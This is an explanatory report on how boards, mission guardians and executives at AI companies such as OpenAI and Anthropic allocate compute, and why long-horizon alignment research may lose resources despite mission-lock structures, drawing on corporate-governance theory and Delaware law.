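# Board-Level Mission Control and Research Resource Allocation at AI Companies

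## Who decides what in an AI company, from the charter to the computing budget

Companies that build advanced AI systems need compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips) used to train, study and run their models. They never have enough, so they have to divide it, along with staff and management attention, among research, products and customers. This resource allocation largely determines which research gets done. At a few of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, a nonprofit or a trust chooses most or all of the directors, an unusual legal structure meant to keep profit from displacing the company's mission.

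An example shows why the structure might or might not matter for research. Suppose an alignment team, whose job is to make AI systems act as people intend, wants a few thousand more chips next quarter to study a problem that will only become serious in systems several years away. The nonprofit or trust can replace directors, but it does not rule on the request, and normally the board doesn't either. Executives and research managers decide, weighing the request against the needs of the next model and of paying customers.

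### Mission locks

A mission lock is a legal device that keeps a company to its stated purpose even when its owners or managers would prefer otherwise. The person or body that holds the lock is called the mission guardian.

OpenAI and Anthropic each combine a guardian with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. On its own, this form is a weak protection. Directors may give up some profit for the public good, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that by default only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. A guardian addresses this by taking over some of the stockholders' power to elect and remove directors.

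At OpenAI, the guardian of the company's mission is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. At Anthropic, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees. The Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

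### The chain of decisions

A company's owners make the first decisions in its charter, the founding legal document that fixes its purpose and the powers of each class of share. They change it rarely, typically when the company raises money. Anthropic, for example, amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create the special shares that the Trust holds. The purpose in such a charter is broad. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Almost any split of chips between alignment research and products would fit that purpose, because a company can always argue that products pay for the research. Anthropic itself argues that effective safety research requires building frontier models (the most capable ones) and that commercial success helps pay for them.

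The people who choose directors come next. They are the guardian, the shareholders or some mixture of the two, and they act when a seat falls vacant or a term ends, perhaps once or twice a year. In April 2026, the Trust put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy.

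The board selects and oversees the chief executive. Boards of large companies usually meet a handful of times a year and vote on large, infrequent matters, such as the annual budget, a merger, or a very big contract. Some of these contracts are for compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $100 billion for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, and a board would normally vote on a commitment of that size. Such a vote determines how much compute the company will have in total, but not who inside the company gets to use it.

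That second question belongs to the chief executive and the other top executives, who take it up far more often. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described how his company handles it in a podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). According to the programme's notes, Anthropic holds daily meetings to allocate compute among model development, internal use and customers. According to the transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, each team presents what it would do with the compute, and the participants discuss the return on investment and can change the allocation at fairly short notice. Rao also said that Anthropic will not reduce the compute for model development below a certain amount, even when this makes it harder to serve customers.

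This floor is the nearest thing to a protected research budget in Rao's account. Rao justified it by the high returns to having the best models, especially among business customers. Some alignment work presumably counts as model development, but the floor covers the category as a whole and doesn't guarantee anything to alignment or any other part of it. The executives who set the floor can presumably also lower it.

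At OpenAI, too, executives decide which lines of work survive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it cancelled Sora, its video generator, because a shortage of compute had forced it to cut projects. These executives also change quickly. Fidji Simo, the second-in-command, left in July 2026, and Brockman has since become more involved at every level of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

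Below the top executives, research leaders turn priorities into budgets for particular teams, though in practice the two levels overlap. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the clearest published description of how this works. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. Kahn's anonymous sources said that higher-ups routinely refused such requests from Superalignment, the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

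More recently, The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology, which suggests a similar process. It also describes a dispute, unrelated to safety, that shows where an appeal can end. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, wanted more compute and staff to work on models that keep learning from new data. People close to Tworek said that the company's leaders refused, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the existing approach more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. The disagreement was about science as well as money, and a director without a research background would have had trouble judging who was right.

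Who represents a team also matters when research leaders draw up the budget. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen reasoned that this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. The change could help or hurt the safety teams' requests for chips, since the executive who now represents them also oversees other research.

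The last link is the team itself, which picks its experiments from day to day within whatever it has received.

### What the teams compete for

Compute is the hardest of these resources to share, because the same chips can do very different jobs. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and answering each user's question then takes a little more computing. Researchers also need chips for the many smaller runs that test their ideas.

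Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, roughly estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Both figures rely on press reports of company projections. Epoch AI calculated the second from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers.

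Epoch AI found that the final training runs for released models use only a small fraction of companies' research compute. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, the median estimate was about 12%, excluding its video models, which is close to the figure for OpenAI. The rest goes to experiments, trial runs and other development work. A company will rarely want to take chips away from a large training run once it has started, but it can choose among hundreds of possible experiments. An alignment team therefore competes for compute mostly with colleagues who have ideas for improving the next model.

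Buying more chips has not ended the competition. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demand has grown too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard for OpenAI to invest in research.

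Rao said that if Anthropic stopped its own employees from using its models, the compute this freed up could serve billions of dollars of revenue. Anthropic chooses not to do that, which Rao presented as taking a long-term view. As his remark shows, any internal use of chips competes with revenue that the company can state in dollars, but nobody can put a dollar figure on what it gains from an alignment experiment that may or may not matter in five years.

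The other resources are harder to count. A team needs staff positions, and executives can move people quickly when they see a reason to. Brockman said that OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems after its models became much better at hacking. Alignment researchers also need access to the newest models, often before release, because the behaviour that worries them may appear only in the most capable systems.

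The last factor is management attention. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. A former senior employee told The Irish Times that the company was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but that directing resources to them was very difficult. Chen rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still made up the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. Both statements could be true. Chen was speaking of long-term research in general, including work towards an automated researcher, and a company can spend most of its compute on that while spending little on alignment.

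### Why long-horizon alignment research is easier to postpone

"Safety research" covers two different activities. The first is preparing a new model for release by testing it for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, and setting up monitoring. The second is long-horizon alignment research, which aims to make future, more capable systems act as intended and has little expected use in current products.

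OpenAI once built this distinction into its organisation chart. According to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), in late 2023 it had a Safety Systems team for the safe deployment of models, a Preparedness team for safety assessments, and a Superalignment team for AI that surpasses human intelligence. In one published experiment, an example of long-horizon work, Superalignment's researchers had a weaker AI model control a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of a problem that people will face if they have to supervise systems smarter than themselves, though no customer needed the experiment.

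Such work is easier to postpone mainly because nothing else is waiting for it. Late tests on a new model delay its launch, so even an executive who cares only about revenue has a reason to give the testers what they need. A long-horizon project can run a year late without delaying any product. Faster releases probably make the imbalance worse. In the July 2026 memo, which WIRED obtained, Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter. Staff who could do either kind of work will tend to end up on whichever has the next deadline.

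Frequent budgeting adds to the problem. A project that needs four years of steady support has to get through sixteen quarterly budgets. Suppose it has a 95% chance of keeping its chips each time, and the decisions are independent. Its chance of getting through all sixteen is 0.95 to the power of 16, or about 44%. So a company could lose most of its long projects without anyone deciding that they were unimportant. Frequent reviews also let a company stop research that isn't working, which is a good reason for having them.

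There is a serious case for favouring nearer-term work. After Superalignment's leaders resigned in May 2024, Altman and Brockman argued for tight feedback loops and rigorous testing, and Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical approaches to making later ones safe. If the problems of future systems already appear in mild forms today, studying today's models may be the best way to prepare. Longer-term research can also become near-term work. In September 2026 Brockman said that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to AI development. If that's right, some research that used to look remote will soon be necessary for a launch and will get chips much more easily. Research on problems that current models don't yet show would still be at risk of getting too few.

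The history of OpenAI's teams only loosely fits the idea that distant work is more vulnerable. The company dissolved Superalignment in 2024, while Safety Systems still exists, but Superalignment had also just lost both of its leaders. Teams that assess current models have not been secure either. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team. The company denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

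### Four views of what a guardian can do

People disagree about how much a guardian at the top of this chain can do for research near the bottom of it.

- **Firing power cannot steer research.** Replacing directors or a chief executive is too drastic and too rare to influence the many small decisions that make up a research budget.
- **Choosing directors works indirectly.** Directors who answer to a guardian will pick executives and set incentives with the mission in mind, and budgets will follow.
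- **Guardians should stay out of budgets.** Executives and researchers know much more about which projects deserve chips, so a guardian who interfered would probably make the research worse.
- **Only rules on the budget itself protect research.** Long-horizon work needs something like a ring-fenced budget, meaning resources that managers may not move to another use without meeting a stated condition.

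## How corporate theory and law separate board oversight from resource allocation

The four views differ partly over how much a board can control when other people propose and carry out almost everything the company does. Economists have studied this problem for decades in ordinary companies, where the usual fear is that managers will spend the owners' money badly. Their work applies fairly directly to mission guardians, who also depend on managers who know more than they do and may want something different. The law determines which decisions belong to the board and who can challenge them in court.

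### The four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why so many organisations survive even though the people who run them bear little of the financial cost of their own mistakes. To explain this, they first divided a decision into four steps, which the table applies to an alignment team's quarterly request for a few thousand chips.

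| Step | Meaning | The compute request |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Proposing a use of resources | The team writes up the experiments it wants to run and the chips it needs |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | Research leaders, or top executives if the request is large, approve, trim or refuse it |
| Implementation | Carrying out the decision | Infrastructure staff assign the chips and the team runs its experiments |
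| Monitoring | Measuring performance and rewarding people for it | Research leaders look at the results and take them into account next quarter |

Fama and Jensen use "decision management" for initiating and implementing a decision, since the same people usually do both, and "decision control" for ratifying and monitoring it. They argue that when decision-makers don't bear the financial consequences, an organisation has to assign the management and the control of each decision to different people. Otherwise managers could approve their own pet projects and then evaluate the results.

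Fama and Jensen's theory explains why the board doesn't appear in the table's account of the request. In their description, a board always keeps the power to hire, fire and pay the top managers, and to ratify and monitor the most important decisions. It delegates most decision management and much decision control to people inside the company. OpenAI's vice president of research exercised decision control well below board level by turning down Superalignment's requests for extra chips.

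Boards hand over so much because of what Fama and Jensen call specific information, which is detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. They call an organisation complex when many people hold such knowledge. Research universities are one of their examples, since even a small one depends on what its individual professors know. An AI company is complex in the same way. A researcher may know that an experiment needs the newest model, or that a cheaper run would answer the same question, and explaining why to a director could take most of a board meeting.

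Large companies also have monitors outside the boardroom. Fama and Jensen point to the stock market, where prices reflect what a company's decisions imply for its future cash flows, and to the threat of a takeover if managers do badly. Neither does much to protect long-horizon alignment research. If a company neglected that research, its share price might rise for years because more chips would be available for products.

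The nonprofit boards that Fama and Jensen describe are closer to a mission guardian. Nobody owns a nonprofit's surplus, so nobody can buy the organisation and replace its managers. Its board therefore has few voting insiders, and many of its directors are donors who serve without pay. At a private university, the trustees are mostly donors rather than research experts. They rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees, and on peer review by outsiders. Universities also tend to appoint deans and presidents for fixed terms, so that a formal evaluation happens whether or not a trustee has noticed a problem.

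The comparison suggests that trustees without technical knowledge can still oversee research if they have regular procedures and independent reviewers. But Fama and Jensen inferred the value of these arrangements mainly from the survival of organisations that use them. They didn't measure whether trustees improve research, and a university can survive for a long time while neglecting some of the work its founders cared about.

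### Formal and real authority

A board can have the right to ratify a decision but know far less about it than the manager who proposes it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguishing formal authority (the legal right to make or overrule a decision) from real authority (effective control over it). Their first example is a board of directors and its management.

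In the model, the board and the manager face several possible projects that look identical at first. Some are bad enough that someone who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The board investigates, and with probability E it learns what each project is worth. Otherwise it learns nothing. The manager also investigates and succeeds with probability e. Investigating takes effort for both, and the higher the probability of success already is, the more effort it takes to raise it further.

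The manager then makes a recommendation and the board decides. An informed board picks the project it likes best, whatever the manager recommends. An uninformed board accepts an informed manager's proposal if their interests are close enough. In the basic version of the model, any overlap is enough, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the manager's favourite project benefits the board on average. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

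Suppose that E is 0.1 and e is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they seem reasonable for part-time directors dealing with full-time research managers.

- The board's own choice prevails with probability 0.1, or 10% of the time.
- The manager's choice prevails when the board is uninformed and the manager is informed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%.
- Nothing changes when both are uninformed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or 9%.

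So the board has formal authority over every decision, while the manager has real authority over about four in five. Whether this is bad for the board depends on how similar their aims are. Aghion and Tirole measure the similarity with a number between 0 and 1, usually written α. If the board's favourite project is worth B to the board, the manager's favourite is worth αB to it on average. Before counting the cost of its own effort, the board can expect

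E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

This comes to about 0.83B when α is 0.9, so the board does well even though it rarely decides for itself. It falls to about 0.51B when α is 0.5.

The board could remedy this by learning more, which means raising E, but that takes directors' time and can give the manager less reason to find out which projects are good. A manager gains from investigating mainly when the board accepts the recommendation, so the incentive weakens the more often the board expects to overrule it. In an AI company, a research leader might put less work into comparing experiments if directors were likely to change the ranking anyway.

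A simple version of the model illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose that the manager's cost of effort rises with the square of e, with units chosen so that e equals 1 − E. If the board raises E from 0.1 to 0.5, e falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With α at 0.9, the board's expected return falls from 0.83B to about 0.73B, and the board would have to be informed about 79% of the time to regain its original return. With α at 0.5, the same change raises the board's expected return from 0.51B to about 0.63B.

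In this example, a board that becomes half-informed and intervenes does worse if its executives share its aims and better if they don't. A lot therefore depends on how closely executives agree with the mission guardian about long-horizon alignment research in particular, since they may agree completely about release testing and still disagree about this research. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal (the party with formal authority, here the board) might bring the two sides' aims closer through recruitment, training and the design of careers. People who say that choosing directors works indirectly are hoping for roughly this effect.

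The board also can't count on managers to fill the gaps in its knowledge. In the model, sharing information that makes the board's investigation easier helps a manager only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of the manager's best outcome that the manager can expect when the board chooses. Well-informed managers with somewhat different aims therefore have a reason to withhold information from their directors.

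Aghion and Tirole identify several other conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overload and urgency. A superior who oversees many activities can't study each of them. When a decision will quickly lose its value, the superior investigates briefly or not at all before approving the proposal. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually end up rubber-stamping the annual report. Anthropic's executives allocate compute in daily meetings, and no outside director could keep up with that.

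If overruling a manager is disruptive, a superior will do it only when the stakes justify the disruption, and replacing a chief executive to overrule a compute budget is very disruptive.

Two points in the paper favour a more active board. In the first, Aghion and Tirole observe that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment decisions at headquarters, because a division manager's preferred choice can harm other divisions, the division's future managers or the whole company. Long-horizon alignment research fits this description well, since most of its benefits would go to people other than the executive who gives up the chips. But Aghion and Tirole also expect superiors to delegate innovative decisions in which they have little experience, and alignment research fits that description too.

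They also distinguish their model from one in which everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong behaviour, such as embezzlement, and closer checking simply makes people behave better. Judging which alignment experiment deserves chips is the kind of problem their model covers. Checking whether a team received the chips allotted in its budget is much more like looking for embezzlement, and a board could do it without much scientific knowledge and without discouraging anyone from finding good projects.

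### How proposals take shape before the board sees them

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager picks from a fixed set of projects. In a real company, projects take shape gradually, and people below the top decide which ones anyone else hears about. Joseph Bower, a professor at Harvard Business School, followed several investment projects through a large, diversified company and described this process in *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970).

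In Bower's account, a project begins with definition, in which specialists notice a problem and work out a technical and financial case for solving it. The project then needs impetus, which it gets when a middle manager agrees to sponsor it. Managers are selective because they lose credibility if they back failures. By the time a proposal reaches senior executives, it has a respected sponsor and a polished case, and the executives approve most of the proposals they see.

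In this account, top management still has influence, but it exerts much of it earlier, by designing the organisation, choosing what to measure and deciding what earns a bonus or a promotion. Bower called this the structural context. It affects which problems specialists write up and which projects look safe to sponsor. If an AI company promotes research managers for improving the next model, few will risk their credibility on a four-year alignment project. Alignment proposals may then never reach the board, so it never has to refuse one.

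More recent research broadly supports this picture. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* describes a traditional pattern in which lower-level managers initiate projects and headquarters selects among them. The best figures on who does the selecting come from a survey that Graham, Harvey and Puri conducted in February 2006 and reported in *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (2015). They contacted about 10,700 chief executives and received 1,180 responses from the United States, a response rate of 11%. About 950 of the American respondents answered the questions on delegation.

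The survey asked who in the management team had the most input into five kinds of decision, including how to divide investment money among the company's divisions. On a scale from 1 (the chief executive decided alone) to 7 (others decided entirely), 38.1% of chief executives gave a 1 or 2 for dividing money among divisions, so they largely made the decision themselves. Only 4.2% gave a 6 or 7. The remaining answers, about 58%, fell in between, so the typical chief executive shares the decision with other managers. Chief executives were more likely to make decisions about mergers and acquisitions largely by themselves, with 46.5% giving a 1 or 2.

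Graham and colleagues think information explains the difference. A chief executive probably knows as much as anyone in the company about a possible merger, but needs the divisions' knowledge to allocate money among them. Chief executives of companies with more than $1 billion in sales had nearly double the odds of delegating more of their investment decisions. So did those who had recently made several acquisitions, perhaps because the acquisitions took up their time.

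The same survey asked how companies choose among divisions. Nearly 79% of American chief executives said a project's ranking by net present value (its expected future cash flows in today's money, minus its cost) was important. About 71% named the divisional manager's reputation for delivering on earlier projects, 65% the timing of cash flows, and 48% senior management's gut feeling. Long-horizon alignment research would do badly on most of these criteria. It has no cash flows to rank, and a team whose results take years has few chances to build a track record. It may depend unusually heavily on an executive's gut feeling, and it can lose that support when the executive leaves.

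Applying these figures to AI companies requires some caution. The survey is twenty years old, 88% of the companies were private, and the median company had sales of only about $62 million. The chief executives also reported on their own influence. Most importantly, the questions covered only the management team, so the survey didn't measure how often a board changed an allocation.

For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. Managers gave boards only one option on 99% of the issues. Boards disagreed with the chief executive at the vote 3.3% of the time. They asked for further information on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%.

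In 63% of meetings, these boards asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's position. A board may also influence decisions without overruling anyone, since managers may drop proposals they expect it to reject. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts how often superiors overrule subordinates has to allow for this self-censorship. Still, a board that sees one option at a time has little chance to compare an alignment project with other uses of the same chips.

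### What Delaware law asks of directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Subsection (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* provides that a corporation's business and affairs shall be "managed by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let a board supervise managers rather than run the company itself. The bylaws and the board's resolutions determine what each officer may do.

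A board may delegate a great deal in this way, as long as it doesn't give up its responsibility altogether. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a stockholder argued that the board of DSC Communications had given up its responsibility by signing a contract that put the chief executive in charge of general management and promised him a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument and treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment like any other. A board may therefore lawfully leave research budgets to its executives.

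If a board does vote on a budget, the business judgment rule protects the decision. Under this rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Someone who challenges the decision has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise the judge won't consider whether the decision was wise. If a board halved the compute for alignment research after hearing an hour of argument, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand, even if many researchers thought it a terrible mistake.

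The rule covers decisions a board makes, and a board usually makes none about an alignment team's chips. A critic might therefore accuse the directors of breaching their duty of oversight by failing to pay attention. This duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, which concerned a healthcare company that had paid large penalties over unlawful payments to doctors. Under the test Delaware courts later settled on, directors breach the duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have such a system and deliberately ignore its warnings.

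Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, although the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria, and a stockholder alleged that the manufacturer's board had no committee, schedule or regular process for discussing food safety. A similar claim might go ahead against the directors of an AI company if they had no way of hearing about violations of laws on the safety of its models.

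The oversight duty under *Caremark* mostly concerns legal compliance and known warnings. In 2009, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims of Citigroup stockholders who had sued the company's directors for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages. The court distinguished between failing to monitor illegal conduct and misjudging a business risk. Spending too little on problems that future AI systems may or may not have looks much more like a misjudged risk. Even a board with a legal duty to receive safety reports has no duty under *Caremark* to spend any particular amount in response.

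### Who can enforce the public benefit

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its stated purpose against profit. If that purpose is to make AI go well for humanity, an alignment researcher could reasonably argue that directors who severely underfund long-term safety work breach their duty.

Two features of the statute make that argument hard to take to court. One is the standard for directors' duty, which they meet if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and avoid a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Almost any division of compute would meet that standard, since sensible people accept the usual arguments for putting products or nearer-term safety work first.

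The law also limits who may sue. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the stated benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At a private company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. If a company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

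A stock market listing would therefore give many more investors the right to sue, but probably few of them would sue over alignment research. Most investors have little reason to complain that a company is spending too much on its products. An investor who cared about the mission might also struggle to find out what the company had done. In 2025 Delaware limited the records stockholders have a right to inspect, in most cases, to formal documents such as the charter, board minutes and materials prepared for the board. If executives divided up the chips without involving the board, the decision might not appear in those documents.

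A mission guardian that holds enough ordinary stock could bring such a suit, but it has little reason to, because it can replace the directors without proving to a judge that their decision was unreasonable. The law thus leaves the protection of research mostly to the board and the people who choose it.

### Decisions a board can keep for itself

A board may do much more than the law requires. It chooses which powers to delegate, and it can normally take a power back by passing a resolution. Many boards already keep a list of reserved matters, which are decisions that managers may not make without the consent of a named body. The list typically includes acquisitions, large loans and contracts above a certain value. A board could add the annual division of research compute, or any cut that would take alignment research below a stated level. Section 141(a) also allows a company's charter, called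 the certificate of incorporation, to give some of the board's powers to someone else, so founders could in principle assign such a decision to a guardian.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, a reservation of this kind would move one ratification decision up to the board. Researchers would still propose and run experiments, and research leaders would still judge most of the results. The board would only have to consider the total or an occasional request to reduce it.

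The board would still need to know enough to refuse a request for the alignment team's chips. Suppose the chief executive tells the directors that a training run needs those chips this week and that the team can easily wait. Directors who have heard only from the chief executive will probably agree, so reserving the decision for the board will have given them formal authority without much real authority. They could judge the request better if they had their own technical adviser or regularly heard from the alignment team directly. Fama and Jensen expect effective boards to ask lower-level managers about their superiors' performance. That only works if the alignment team's leader can contradict the chief executive without being fired or losing the team's chips for the next quarter.

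A reservation made by board resolution is also easy to undo, because the directors who passed it can repeal it at their next meeting and outsiders would have little chance of stopping them. This is one reason some people prefer to put such rules in a charter or a contract.

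## The view that the power to fire a chief executive cannot steer research

A board that leaves every budget to its executives can still replace the chief executive, and a guardian can replace directors who refuse to act. Many people see this as the point of a mission lock, since executives who neglect the mission can lose their jobs. Critics think power over board seats is much weaker than it sounds, and there are good reasons to think it is weakest over research.

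### Why critics doubt power over board seats

Much of the published criticism concerns Anthropic. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. In the comments, Stein-Perlman added that an AI company's documents may not reflect who really holds power. A commenter suggested that the board might be powerless against staff and executives.

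Ozzie Gooen, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, said more generally that few boards are very effective and that outsiders often find it hard to tell which ones are. Gooen therefore thinks people should expect such structures to be mediocre, especially in extreme cases, until they see a lot of evidence to the contrary.

The Trust has since gained formal power. It can now appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day the company listed on the stock market. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to take over once enough founders leave, but sees it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

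Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, had a similar concern about the trustees' expertise. When he reviewed the Trust earlier in 2026, its three members were Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. Kingston thought they might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but alignment less so.

None of these critics was writing mainly about research budgets, but their doubts are more serious for budgets because a board that could act against a flagrant betrayal of the mission might still do nothing while research gradually lost chips.

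### Many small cuts and one drastic penalty

A board can only keep or dismiss a chief executive, while executives divide up compute in small amounts every quarter or even every day. Hardly any single refusal of compute would justify dismissing the chief executive, so the board has no obvious moment to act.

An alignment team's share of compute can shrink even if no one refuses its requests. Suppose the team has 8% of a company's research compute, and the company's total doubles every year while the team's amount stays the same. The team's share falls to 4% after one year, 2% after two and 1% after three.

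The board normally doesn't see these decisions, and its role can be unclear even in much bigger ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

When directors do ask about a refusal, they will usually hear a plausible reason, such as that the chips were needed for a training run or that the experiment could wait for a better model. At Anthropic, an executive could also cite the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI. An executive who sincerely believes that safety depends on staying at the frontier can refuse alignment researchers' requests year after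 year with a clear conscience.

These reasons make the evidence very weak. Suppose a chief executive who takes alignment seriously refuses 40% of the team's requests because chips are scarce, while one who is starving the team refuses 60%. The directors initially think there is a 20% chance that theirs is starving the team, or odds of 1 to 4. Each refusal multiplies those odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and each approval divides them by 1.5. One refusal raises the directors' estimate only to about 27%.

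To get above 50%, the directors have to see four more refusals than approvals. If the chief executive is starving the team of resources, this takes twenty requests on average, or five years at one request a quarter. These numbers are invented, but directors face the same difficulty whenever a conscientious executive and a neglectful one behave fairly similarly.

The example also assumes that the directors see every request. In practice they learn about research mostly from the chief executive, whom they would have to discipline, or from people whose careers depend on the chief executive. In the earlier terms, the chief executive has real authority over what the board knows, even though the board has formal authority over the chief executive's job. An executive could probably keep the directors calm without lying, for example by reporting that the company has published forty safety papers.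 Few directors would know to ask how many of those papers concerned future systems.

### Why dismissal is expensive and may change little

A board convinced that it has grounds to fire the chief executive still has to consider what the dismissal would do to the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from the wrong people, because they limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave shares to employees and technology suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they have a large interest in future profits and can cripple the company by leaving.

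Employees' financial stake can be very large. In February 2024, OpenAI staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. They could also find other jobs easily. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

Microsoft had influence of its own because it supplied OpenAI's compute. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Anthropic has similar ties to Google and Amazon, which had together invested some $6 billion in it by 2024, according to TIME. Amazon also sells it computing capacity. A supplier worried about its investment could delay the next contract without cutting off existing compute.

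One episode is weak evidence of how damaging a dismissal is, and the chapter describes its account of the board's defeat as partly speculative. Stokel-Walker also notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal. Staff might react differently if a board removed someone for breaking a promise to the company's own researchers.

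Investors can also retaliate against a guardian that dismisses a chief executive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors remove its guardians. Trustees who used their power once might lose it, so they would have to consider whether an alignment team's budget was worth that risk.

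Even if a board succeeds in firing the chief executive, the company still has the same rivals and the same bills. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. A new chief executive would need enormous revenue to pay for them, and so would have the same reasons as the old one to prioritize the next model.

A public exchange about Anthropic illustrates how much competition dictates an executive's choices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the critic Nathan Calvin listed choices that seemed at odds with the company's concern for safety, including $500 billion in compute deals, heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the deals and the use of compute were ordinary business, and that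 the policy change was necessary for flexibility. If executives at a company founded by safety-minded people regard all this as normal, a successor probably would too.

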